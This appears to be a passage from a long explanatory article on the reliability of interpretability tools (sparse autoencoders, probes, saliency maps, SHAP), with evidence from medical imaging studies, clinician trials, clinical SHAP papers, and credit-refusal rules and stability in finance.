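Across all the models and layers tested, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better than the random baselines in 41 of 60 comparisons on detecting and editing concepts. The paper's summary nevertheless reports that the baselines "match" them, with 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines, and none of the three baselines matches the trained autoencoder in every column.

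The baseline that does best at editing is also less random than it sounds, because its constraint leaves plenty of room for learning. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, a direction can meet this constraint and still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature of the model. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

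The warning about scores holds despite these objections. When the feature directions were fixed at random, the best single feature still detected concepts with an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The autoencoder has 73,728 features, so for almost any concept, some will correlate with it by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones an autoencoder found. One common type of autoencoder reproduced about two thirds of the variation but found only 3 of the 3,200 features. Another type found nearly all of them, but only 43% when some features were much rarer than others. Reproducing the activations well is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. The researchers present these results as a criticism of the usual measures, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

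### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A scan contains thousands of small volumes, and testing 1,000 of them at the usual 5% threshold will make about 50 look significant by chance. The analysis had not corrected for this.

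*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the results saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders give on networks with random weights are the same kind of false positive, in which a study compares a tool's result with the wrong baseline or with none. A null hypothesis is the uninteresting explanation that a finding has to rule out. For a probe with two possible answers, people often take the null hypothesis to be guessing, with 50% accuracy. The paper recommends instead comparing the probe with one trained on a network of the same design with random weights.

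In the proposed test, the researcher randomises the network $B$ times, repeats the whole analysis each time, and counts how many random networks do at least as well as the real one. If that number is $k$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1}.$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the real one, $p$ is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If three match it, $p$ is 4/21, or 0.19, and the finding could easily be an artefact.

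The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, an older language model, comparing them with probes on 100 random versions of the network. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, because much of it is already in the input word and survives passing through random layers.

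A third experiment tested whether a small Pythia model represents where places are. The researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained word representations. Those representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in coordinates, and a probe still recovered about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did significantly better than the random ones by the end. So the model learns some geography beyond what is in its word representations, but a comparison with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much its layers add.

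The paper acknowledges that beating a random network is a low bar. Its broader proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, which can be uncertain or wrong, like an estimate from a clinical trial. Researchers would state which questions about the model the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how to measure errors. They would then report the remaining error, how much the result varies between runs, and any rival explanation that fits equally well.

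The last item, ruling out rival explanations, is the hardest. Suppose a researcher looks for a part of the network with units A and B that reproduces its behaviour on its own. Unit A does, unit B does, and so do the two together. More data of the same kind will never separate these three explanations, but an intervention can. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output, which an explanation based on B alone can't account for. In a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the rivals, so sometimes a researcher can honestly report only a list of the explanations that still fit.

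Researchers have only recently begun to calculate proper margins of error for attribution scores. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) write in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* that there was no method for putting a confidence interval on the average size of SHAP scores, ignoring sign, which is used for the standard ranking. Averaging the sizes of the estimated scores gives a biased result. Suppose a feature has no real effect, but errors in the fitted model give it a score of +0.1 for half the people and −0.1 for the rest. The average size is 0.1, so the ranking chart shows the feature as having an effect.

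Whitehouse and colleagues correct for errors in the model and smooth out the sharp corner that taking absolute values creates at zero. In large samples their estimates then follow a normal distribution, so an analyst can calculate a confidence interval. The interval describes the true relationship between the features and the outcome, not the model a bank has deployed. It also doesn't account for the choice of background data, because the method assumes one definition of an absent feature.

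### The cheapest check for each tool

Most of these checks take little computation. Anyone who has saved a model's activations can retrain a simple probe on new labels without running the model again, and redrawing a saliency map with random weights requires no training. The label test also works for tabular data, where retraining a typical model is usually quick.

| Tool | Cheapest check | What a failure permits someone to say | What a pass permits someone to say |
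|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Randomise all the weights and redraw the map of the same picture | If the map looks the same: "This map is not evidence of what the network learned" | If it changes: "The map depends on the weights", though it may still be mostly noise |
| SHAP or LIME ranking | Shuffle the outcomes, retrain the model and compare the scores | If they are similar: "This ranking may not reflect any real pattern in the outcomes" | If they differ clearly: "The ranking depends on how the features relate to the outcome", though not that the order is right or causal |
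| Probe | Train the same probe on arbitrary labels that allow the same shortcuts | If it scores nearly as well: "We can't tell whether the probe found the property or memorised" | If it scores much worse: "The activations contain information about the property", though the model may not use it |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | List the different tokens that activate it in its top examples | If there are only one or two: "This may just detect a word, as features of random networks do" | If there are many with a common theme: "It responds to more than a single word", though the label may be wrong and the model may not use the feature |

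## What has gone wrong in medicine?

A saliency map can pass the weight test and still highlight the wrong part of a scan. Radiologists need to know whether the highlighted area covers the disease, and the test doesn't measure that. Medical researchers have measured it directly, and have also tested whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice. The many clinical papers that use SHAP provide further evidence, because they show how researchers interpret its scores in ordinary work.

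### Do saliency maps mark the abnormality?

Arun and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. One collection was for finding pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and the other was for finding pneumonia. Doctors had already marked the abnormal areas. The researchers scored how well the brightest pixels of each map matched the marked area, from 0 to 1, and compared the maps with networks designed to locate the abnormality:

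| Condition | Eight saliency methods | Network trained to locate it |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.024 to 0.224 | 0.404 |
| Pneumonia | 0.160 to 0.519 | 0.596 |

On this measure, random dots would score roughly the share of the image that the abnormality covers. A pneumothorax is often a thin sliver, which partly explains the low scores. The specialised networks also had an advantage because they were trained on images with the abnormality marked, while the classifiers behind the maps were trained only on which images showed disease. A hospital that wants to locate an abnormality would still do better with the specialised network. Each of the eight methods failed at least one of the study's four criteria: accurate location, sensitivity to weight randomisation, consistency between networks of the same design, and consistency between networks of different designs.

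*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists drew reference outlines of ten kinds of abnormality, and three others outlined them independently to show how closely experts agree. All seven methods matched the reference outlines significantly worse than the three radiologists did. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but it fell furthest behind the radiologists on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes. Such tests are still not routine. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports that several papers on diagnosing glaucoma from eye images used saliency maps without evaluating them systematically.

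Newer results are no better. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps of 3D scans without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed accurately to its core. This was one radiologist's opinion of one network's maps, in a paper promoting a rival method.

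When a map highlights the wrong place, it may be misrepresenting a sound network, or it may be correctly showing that the network relies on something other than the disease. Comparing the map with a radiologist's outline can't show which is true. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) used a measure closer to faithfulness. It keeps only the parts of a chest X-ray that a map ranks highest, adds the rest back gradually, and tracks how quickly the network's prediction recovers. Choosing the parts at random scored 0.683. Two versions of Integrated Gradients did better, at 0.711 and 0.735, but the other five methods did worse than random, including Grad-CAM at 0.594.

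The method that came closest to the radiologists' outlines in one study did worse than random choice in another. The 2024 paper advises caution about its own measure, because its results conflicted with those of a related measure and with the visual impression that Grad-CAM's maps were more focused. Researchers have not agreed on a test that hospitals could use to choose between the methods.

In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (2026), surgeons gave saliency maps the lowest average satisfaction score of the techniques they compared. One objected that the map "focuses more on the most obvious anatomical delineations" than on the areas between them, where surgery is most dangerous. This fits Clark and colleagues' finding that image attributions often follow contrast.

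### Do explanations help clinicians catch a wrong prediction?

Even an inaccurate map would be useful if it helped a doctor recognise that the model shouldn't be trusted. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

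Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a model with a deliberate bias, such as predicting heart failure for patients with a high body mass index. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change (points) |
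|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model, no heatmap | about 76% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | about 77% | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no heatmap | about 62% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | about 64% | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points, and adding heatmaps raised it by about two. That gain could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain. Even a 7.2-point gain would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without any AI.

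Specialists reading brain scans also gained little from heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a saliency heatmap as well. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The surgeons worked through the three conditions in sequence, so practice may also have contributed to the improvement. The same review describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heatmaps highly for trust and understandability, but the survey did not test whether the heatmaps deserved that trust.

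Some studies do report benefits, such as *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024). But that study included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. A fair test must also include wrong advice, because otherwise accuracy will rise even if explanations only make people more willing to agree with a computer.

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024) reviewed ten studies and found that explanations increased trust in five, had no clear effect in three, and could either increase or decrease it in two. In one of the ten, Gaube and colleagues showed 223 physicians X-rays with or without annotations. The annotations made internal and emergency medicine doctors more accurate, but not radiologists.

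Another study, by Naiseh and colleagues, followed 41 medical practitioners making decisions about chemotherapy. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations. This is over-reliance, though the reviewers rated the risk of bias in all ten studies as moderate or higher. In earlier interviews by the same team, doctors and pharmacists often skipped explanations or looked at them only to confirm what they already thought.

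*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) recorded where intensive-care doctors looked during simulated prescribing decisions. The doctors paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but no more attention to the explanations that came with them. The researchers had used identical explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so reading them more carefully would not have revealed the danger. The experiment shows that doctors can be suspicious of extreme advice without an explanation's help, but it can't show whether a more informative explanation would have helped.

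The best counter-evidence comes from people without medical training. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025) studied how they interpreted radiology reports. When both the person and the AI had been wrong, people's judgements shifted to the right answer after they saw an explanation of the AI's prediction. Explanations may therefore prompt people to think again. This may work better for a written report, which a reader can check, than for a highlighted patch on an X-ray. None of the clinician studies above has shown the same effect.

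### How clinical papers interpret SHAP

Many clinicians probably first meet SHAP in a journal article. Nobody appears to have systematically counted how often clinical prediction papers describe its scores as causes or omit settings such as the background data. The nearest count is from business research, where *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* examined 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME and classed the interpretations in 42.5% as problematic. One typical claim was that positive scores show a "facilitative effect" on the outcome.

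Causal wording was common in medicine before SHAP existed. *Position* (2024), a paper on causal methods in science, reports that 31% of observational studies from 2006 in four leading obesity and nutrition journals had inappropriate causal language in the title or abstract. It also cites a study of 199 systematic reviews of observational studies, in which about half of the reviews that did not state a causal aim still used causal language. Clinical SHAP papers probably continue this habit, but neither figure applies to them.

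In a small survey, Kim, Lee and Seo (2024, *CLE-SH*) examined 33 accessible biomedical papers from one week of April 2024 that used SHAP with machine learning. About 85% had a summary plot. Of the papers that left some features out of the plot, only 15% had used a selection method, and most showed a round number of features, such as 10 or 20, without giving a reason. Only one paper applied statistics to its SHAP values, and it did not do so to check them. Kim and colleagues offer software that chooses the number of features with a statistical test, but by default it always chooses between 10 and 20.

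Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare: to Explain, to Predict, or to Describe?*, show why the wording matters. They invented a population in which they knew every cause of kidney disease, then trained a model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients. The model predicted well, with an accuracy score of 0.80 (where 0.5 is guessing) and realistic probabilities. These are three of the features on its SHAP chart:

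| Feature | What the researchers built in | What the chart shows |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin prescription | No effect on kidney disease; diabetes leads to both | The most important feature, raising the prediction |
| Age | Raises the risk | Lowers the prediction |
| Smoking | Raises the risk by raising blood pressure | The least important feature |

Insulin ranks first because the model had no record of diabetes, so a prescription was the best available sign of it. Smoking ranks last because blood pressure provides most of the same information. The effect of age is reversed because the data include only hospital patients. Both age and kidney disease put people in hospital, so a young patient there is more likely than an old one to have been admitted because of kidney disease. SHAP described the model correctly in all three cases, but a doctor who stopped a patient's insulin because of the chart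 could do serious harm.

### Three papers that warn against causal readings

Many recent papers warn readers not to treat SHAP scores as causes. The warning is useful only if the rest of the paper follows it, and three papers from 2026 follow it to different degrees.

*Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome* (Luo, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied 254 patients with a brain haemorrhage, 56 of whom were dead or severely disabled three months later. The methods section states that SHAP "does not infer causality", but the discussion states that high values of certain texture features in the CT scan "significantly increased the risk of poor functional outcome". The researchers also altered these features for a borderline patient, and the predicted risk changed. They took this as support for the idea that uneven density in the clot carries information about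 recovery. But changing an important input will change any model's output, so this result is evidence about how the model works, not about blood clots.

The paper also doesn't explain its SHAP ranking well enough. Age, heart rate and respiratory rate were among the main predictors, yet none of them differed significantly between patients with good and poor outcomes. A curved relationship could explain this, since the model predicted the worst outcomes for patients aged 40 to 60. Chance could also explain it, because the data included only 56 poor outcomes. The paper's practical advice is more careful than its wording elsewhere. It suggests closer monitoring and tighter blood pressure control for high-risk patients, but only after tests at other hospitals.

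Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, mostly keep to their warning. They predicted live births from 7,773 cycles of fertility treatment, and state that a high score for embryo quality is not evidence that changing it would change the chance of a birth. They also suggest that doctors use the scores when advising individual patients. The difficulty is what "embryo quality" means in their data:

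| Grade | Embryos transferred | Average SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, not high quality | −1.16 |
| 2 | Two, neither high quality | −0.94 |
| 3 | One, high quality | +0.24 |
| 4 | Two, one of them high quality | +0.25 |
| 5 | Two, both high quality | +0.42 |

The grade mixes quality with quantity. Moving from grade 3 to grade 4 means adding a poorer embryo to a good one, which doesn't improve quality. The number of embryos is also a separate feature in the model, so credit for the prediction is split between the two. The methods section explains the grades, but according to the discussion, each improvement in grade raised the predicted chance of a birth. A doctor who relied on the chart could easily mislead a patient. The scores are also hard to use because they are probably in log-odds, as a score of −1.16 can't be a change in probability.

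*Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes* (2026) covers patients taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. It warns that influential predictors may just be markers of severe disease. In the same passage, it suggests that such models could help with "individualized treatment planning" and guide "therapeutic optimization strategies", though it calls these uses exploratory. Choosing a treatment requires knowing what each option would cause, and the paper has just said that its scores can't show causation.

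Three papers are too few to show how common these problems are. But all three include causal disclaimers, so checking papers for such disclaimers would be a poor way to count misuse.

### What reporting guidelines cover

Luo and colleagues consulted TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting clinical prediction models, and Fu and colleagues followed it in reporting their study. Neither paper's main text names the background data used to compute the SHAP scores. Zhang, Xu and Smith write in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (2026) that TRIPOD+AI mainly covers complete reporting of methods, not how researchers produce and check explanations. *Machine Learning Models for Glycemic Prediction*, a 2026 review of diabetes research, recommends that studies report the missing details: the explanation method, its reference data, whether the explanation covers one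 patient or the whole model, how stable it is, and whether clinicians evaluated it.

Studies often leave out even basic definitions. *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 77 studies and found incomplete reporting of what the features meant and why researchers had chosen a particular explanation. As the embryo grades show, a reader can't interpret a high score for a feature without knowing how the researchers defined that feature.

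Zhang and colleagues also propose repeating the SHAP analysis on, for example, 1,000 random resamples of the data and rejecting a model if its top features keep changing places. This would catch rankings that depend on chance, a real danger in a study with 56 poor outcomes, but not stable rankings that people misread. In the simulated kidney data, for example, insulin would probably come first in nearly every resample.

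They would also reject a model if its explanations depended mainly on features with no plausible biological mechanism. This check could discard good models. In the simulation by Carriero and colleagues, it would count against insulin prescription, a feature that helped the model predict kidney disease. Carriero and colleagues warn that an effect in an unexpected direction does not necessarily mean a model works badly. A strange ranking justifies investigating how the data were collected, but not automatically rejecting the model.

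### Should validation replace explanation?

If explanations neither locate disease reliably nor help clinicians catch errors, doctors may need another reason to trust a model. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that this reason should be thorough testing on new patients. A bright patch on a heat map of a chest X-ray may cover fluid in the lung, the edge of the heart and a blood vessel, and the map doesn't show which of these affected the model's output. Doctors are likely to assume that the model used whatever they would have used. The map therefore looks most convincing when it highlights the area they would have examined, whether or not the model used relevant evidence there.

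*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2026) takes a similar position and adds the opposite risk, that doctors will dismiss a good model because its explanation conflicts with what they know. It argues that trust should depend on validation and on impact studies, which measure whether using a model improves decisions about care. Doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, even though nobody fully understands how.

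*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (2026) reviewed 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024 and found that only 193 had validated their explanations in any way. Of those, 104 relied on the opinions of experts or users, and only 10 on quantitative measures. Experts can judge whether a heatmap looks plausible, but a plausible heatmap can still misrepresent how the network works.

However, the models themselves are also rarely tested. The same review cites an analysis of 717 AI radiology devices that the US regulator had authorised. Only 5% had been tested prospectively, meaning on patients enrolled for the purpose rather than on old records, and 8% had been tested with a person in the loop. A hospital that gave up explanations today would often have little validation to rely on instead.

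Explanations can also help researchers find faults in a model. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The networks' accuracy scores were above 0.99 on new images from the same sources, but below 0.8 on images from other hospitals. Saliency maps highlighted text markers and the edges of the images as well as the lungs, suggesting that the networks relied partly on details that differed between the sources of the COVID-19 images and the sources of the others. The researchers then altered the images and confirmed that the markers affected the predictions.

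Testing at other hospitals showed that the networks failed, the maps suggested a reason, and the altered images confirmed it. The maps alone would have been weak evidence, as the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues suggests, but without them the researchers would have known much less about what to alter.

Explanations can also reveal dangers that ordinary validation misses. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. One learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals gave patients with asthma more intensive care and more of them survived. Tests at other hospitals with the same policy would have confirmed it. But if a hospital had used the predictions to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would have lost the care that kept them alive. People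 noticed the problem because they could read the model's rules. An impact study might have found it too, but only after putting patients at risk.

This is a stronger argument for readable models than for SHAP. In two of the 2026 papers above, logistic regression did nearly as well as the model that needed SHAP. Luo and colleagues report accuracy scores of 0.806 for regression and 0.809 for their random forest, and Fu and colleagues report 0.737 and 0.762 with the same eight features. Regression removes doubt about whether the explanation matches the model, but Carriero and colleagues point out that readers often mistake its coefficients for causes too.

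In *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, Komatsu (2026) defends another use of these tools, which is to suggest hypotheses about organs that doctors can't easily examine. Surgeons rarely take samples from the aorta, for example, so researchers have to infer what happens there from scans and the course of the disease. Komatsu recommends comparing several models, estimating how uncertain the rankings are, and testing any resulting hypothesis on separate data. With this approach, a misleading score wastes some research time but doesn't decide anyone's treatment.

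The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different users in mind. A developer looking for faults can follow up a suspicious heatmap with experiments. A doctor with a patient waiting doesn't have time for that, and the clinician studies give little reason to think the heatmap will help, so the case for validation is much stronger for the doctor's purpose.

### Which failures reached patients?

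None of the studies described here traces patient harm to a misread explanation. The saliency map failures were found in tests on stored images. Jabbour and colleagues used written cases, and the eye-tracking study used a simulation. Luo and colleagues say their model is not ready for clinical use. In cancer imaging, 45 of the 371 studies reported building their model into a decision support system, and few of those reached clinical use.

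The lack of reported harm is weak evidence that patients are safe, because hardly anyone is looking for it. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of sepsis research, found 64 studies that reported explanations, but few that linked them to treatment decisions or to what clinicians did. If a doctor accepted a wrong prediction because the heatmap looked right, the patient's notes would probably record only the wrong diagnosis.

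Doctors can already use some explanations that have not been tested in such studies. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that predicts *E. coli* infection in intensive care, with an accuracy score of 0.745, which they call modest for clinical use. Its developers put it online as a calculator with SHAP charts for individual patients. Doctors can change two of the model's most influential features, sedative use and potassium levels, but the charts can't show whether changing either would prevent an infection.

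## What has gone wrong in finance?

Banks use attribution scores in two ways. Staff who review suspicious payments can see a chart of the scores while they decide, and refused borrowers can receive a short list of reasons that the lender derived from the same kind of scores. An April 2026 experiment provides the best evidence on the first use because it compared people's decisions with and without a chart.

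### Reviewing suspicious cases

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, 37 people reviewed 3,735 cases, about 100 each, on a screen modelled on professional risk software. The screen showed a model's risk score for each case. Except in the control condition, it also showed a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley scores and a few automatically generated sentences based on them, such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing.

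The researchers compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in what they substitute for an absent feature. Each participant saw one version, chosen at random. The table gives odds ratios, adjusted for case difficulty and participant experience. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means the same odds as with no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average across all the explanations.

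| What replaces an absent feature | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values taken together from another case | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values taken separately from different cases | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
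| Values from an altered copy with another prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with a chosen range of predictions | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but the margins of error are wide. The version with the highest ratio scored 1.19, with a range of roughly 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

Three versions of the explanation multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 1.5 to 1.6. With an odds ratio of 1.58, someone who would have called half their decisions "strong" without an explanation would call about 61% of them "strong" with one. The clearest version was not among these three, so asking analysts which chart they find clear would not reveal which one makes them overconfident.

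The charts for two of the three versions also often named the wrong top feature, yet participants became more confident after seeing them. The researchers needed scores within milliseconds, so they trained a neural network to approximate each version. The network picked the same top feature as a slower, more exact calculation only 63% of the time for the version based on similar cases, and 53% of the time for the one based on altered copies. These errors also weaken the finding on accuracy for those two versions, because exact charts might have helped more.

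The paper describes the overall result as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The figures show only that people became more confident without being right more often. A direct test of deference would compare how often people followed wrong scores with and without a chart. Participants made far more mistakes when the model's score was wrong, but that may be because cases that are hard for a model are also hard for people.

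Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and only one of the five datasets contained card payments. The other datasets covered pregnancy risks, German loans, home-equity credit and personal income. Most participants said they had no special knowledge of the field. The professionals were about 12% faster than the rest on a typical case but no more accurate. The experiment is better evidence about technically minded people in general than about experienced analysts working with their own bank's data. Five of the seven researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software and has little obvious reason to understate how useful explanations are. Independent researchers should still repeat the test with more professionals.

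### From scores to reasons for a refusal

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell refused applicants why, or to tell them that they can ask. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, these notices make lending decisions more transparent. A lender that uses SHAP could produce the reasons like this:

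1. Compute the applicant's SHAP scores against a reference group.
2. Keep the features that counted against the applicant.
3. Add together the scores of features that describe the same thing, such as six monthly repayment records.
4. Take the largest few and replace each with a standard phrase, such as "length of employment".

The first step depends on the background data, and the official guidance allows more than one choice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the detailed rules, explains the choices in its *Comment for 1002.9*. For a system based on credit scores, the lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for either people who only just passed or all applicants. The factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average become the reasons.

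These methods can give different answers. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and requires 100 points to pass. This invented applicant has 75:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Shortfall against those who just passed | Shortfall against all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 25 | 35 | 55 | 10 | 30 |
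| Income | 20 | 40 | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 27 | 40 | −3 | 10 |
| Total | 75 | 102 | 130 | 27 | 55 |

The applicant's main problem is income when they are compared with people who just passed, but payment record when they are compared with everyone. The length of their credit history counts in their favour in the first comparison and against them in the second. Because this model adds up points, each shortfall equals the SHAP score with its sign reversed, provided the software fills in absent features from the same reference group. The change in the top reason therefore comes entirely from the choice of group.

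Neither list shows the applicant how to get the loan. If the applicant learned that income was the main reason and raised their income to the average of those who just passed, they would have 95 points and fail again. Raising the payment record to the average of all applicants would bring the total to 105, which is enough.

A letter that listed both factors would hide much of the disagreement. In its comment, the CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but says more than four are unlikely to help. It also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either approved method, but doesn't define how similar they must be. In this example the two approved methods disagree with each other, so the standard is little help to a lender choosing between SHAP settings.

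Under the comment, the lender's reasons must accurately describe the factors it scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the letter must mention it. But the letter need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, which makes it less useful to them. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant had moved too recently.

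### What the rules require in December 2026

The CFPB has withdrawn its most specific statements about algorithms, including two circulars withdrawn on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Under Circular 2022-03, on refusals based on complex models, lenders could not excuse a failure to comply by calling their technology "too complicated or opaque to understand" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) covered the proper use of sample refusal forms.

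The withdrawal removed the agency's commentary on algorithms, but the duty to give accurate reasons remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, which implements the Act. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how consumers' lawyers can still use withdrawn guidance in court.

The CFPB has also changed Regulation B itself. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists three main changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, none of which concerns refusal notices. One matters for audits because it removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could break the rule if it disadvantaged a protected group. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB over the changes on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair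 Lending Protections*.

European law comes closer to requiring the information a refused applicant wants. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained this right in February 2025, in a case involving the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. After an automated credit check, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month.

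The Court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, but the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different data. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

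A SHAP chart doesn't provide the information the Court suggested. In the example above, a score of −20 for income shows how far the applicant falls below a group's average, but it doesn't show that an applicant with 20 more points would still fail. A lender can find this out directly by entering different values into the model.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for people to get a clear explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision that seriously affects them. The Act classes credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so customers can't rely on Article 86 when a fraud model blocks their payments. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that define high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for credit scoring. Article 86 has little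 practical effect without those rules, so applicants who are refused credit may not be able to use it yet.

Bank supervisors mostly want to know whether a bank controls the risks of its models, not whether an applicant gets a useful letter. *Managing Explanations*, a 2025 paper from the Bank for International Settlements, argues that supervisors may need to accept some complex models that are hard to explain, if the models perform better and the bank has adequate safeguards. US banking agencies have also moved towards flexibility, with revised guidance on model risk that Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections* describes as more principles-based. Banks will probably have more freedom to decide how thoroughly to check an explanation tool.

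### Which reasons survive retraining?

Lenders retrain their models from time to time, and training usually involves some randomness. If the reasons for a refusal depend on that randomness, two applicants with the same record could get refusal letters with different reasons, based on models that predict equally well.

*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) measured how much randomness alone changes SHAP rankings. The researchers trained 100 XGBoost models on data about 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan, 22% of which defaulted the following month. The models differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. They performed almost equally well, with an AUROC between 0.774 and 0.781. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen account that defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen one that didn't, so random guessing scores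 0.5.

The features at the top and very bottom of the ranking hardly changed position. The customer's credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. But one feature in the middle, which recorded a customer's use of revolving credit in August, took 25 different positions between 15th and 61st out of 79.

The researchers summarised the agreement with a statistic called Kendall's W,

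$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

where $m$ is the number of models and $n$ the number of features. To get $S$, they added up each feature's ranks across all the models, then summed the squared differences between these totals and their average. $W$ is 1 if every model gives the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. With 100 models, it almost equals the average rank correlation between two of them. It was 0.93 for the top five features and 0.34 for a group of six in the middle.

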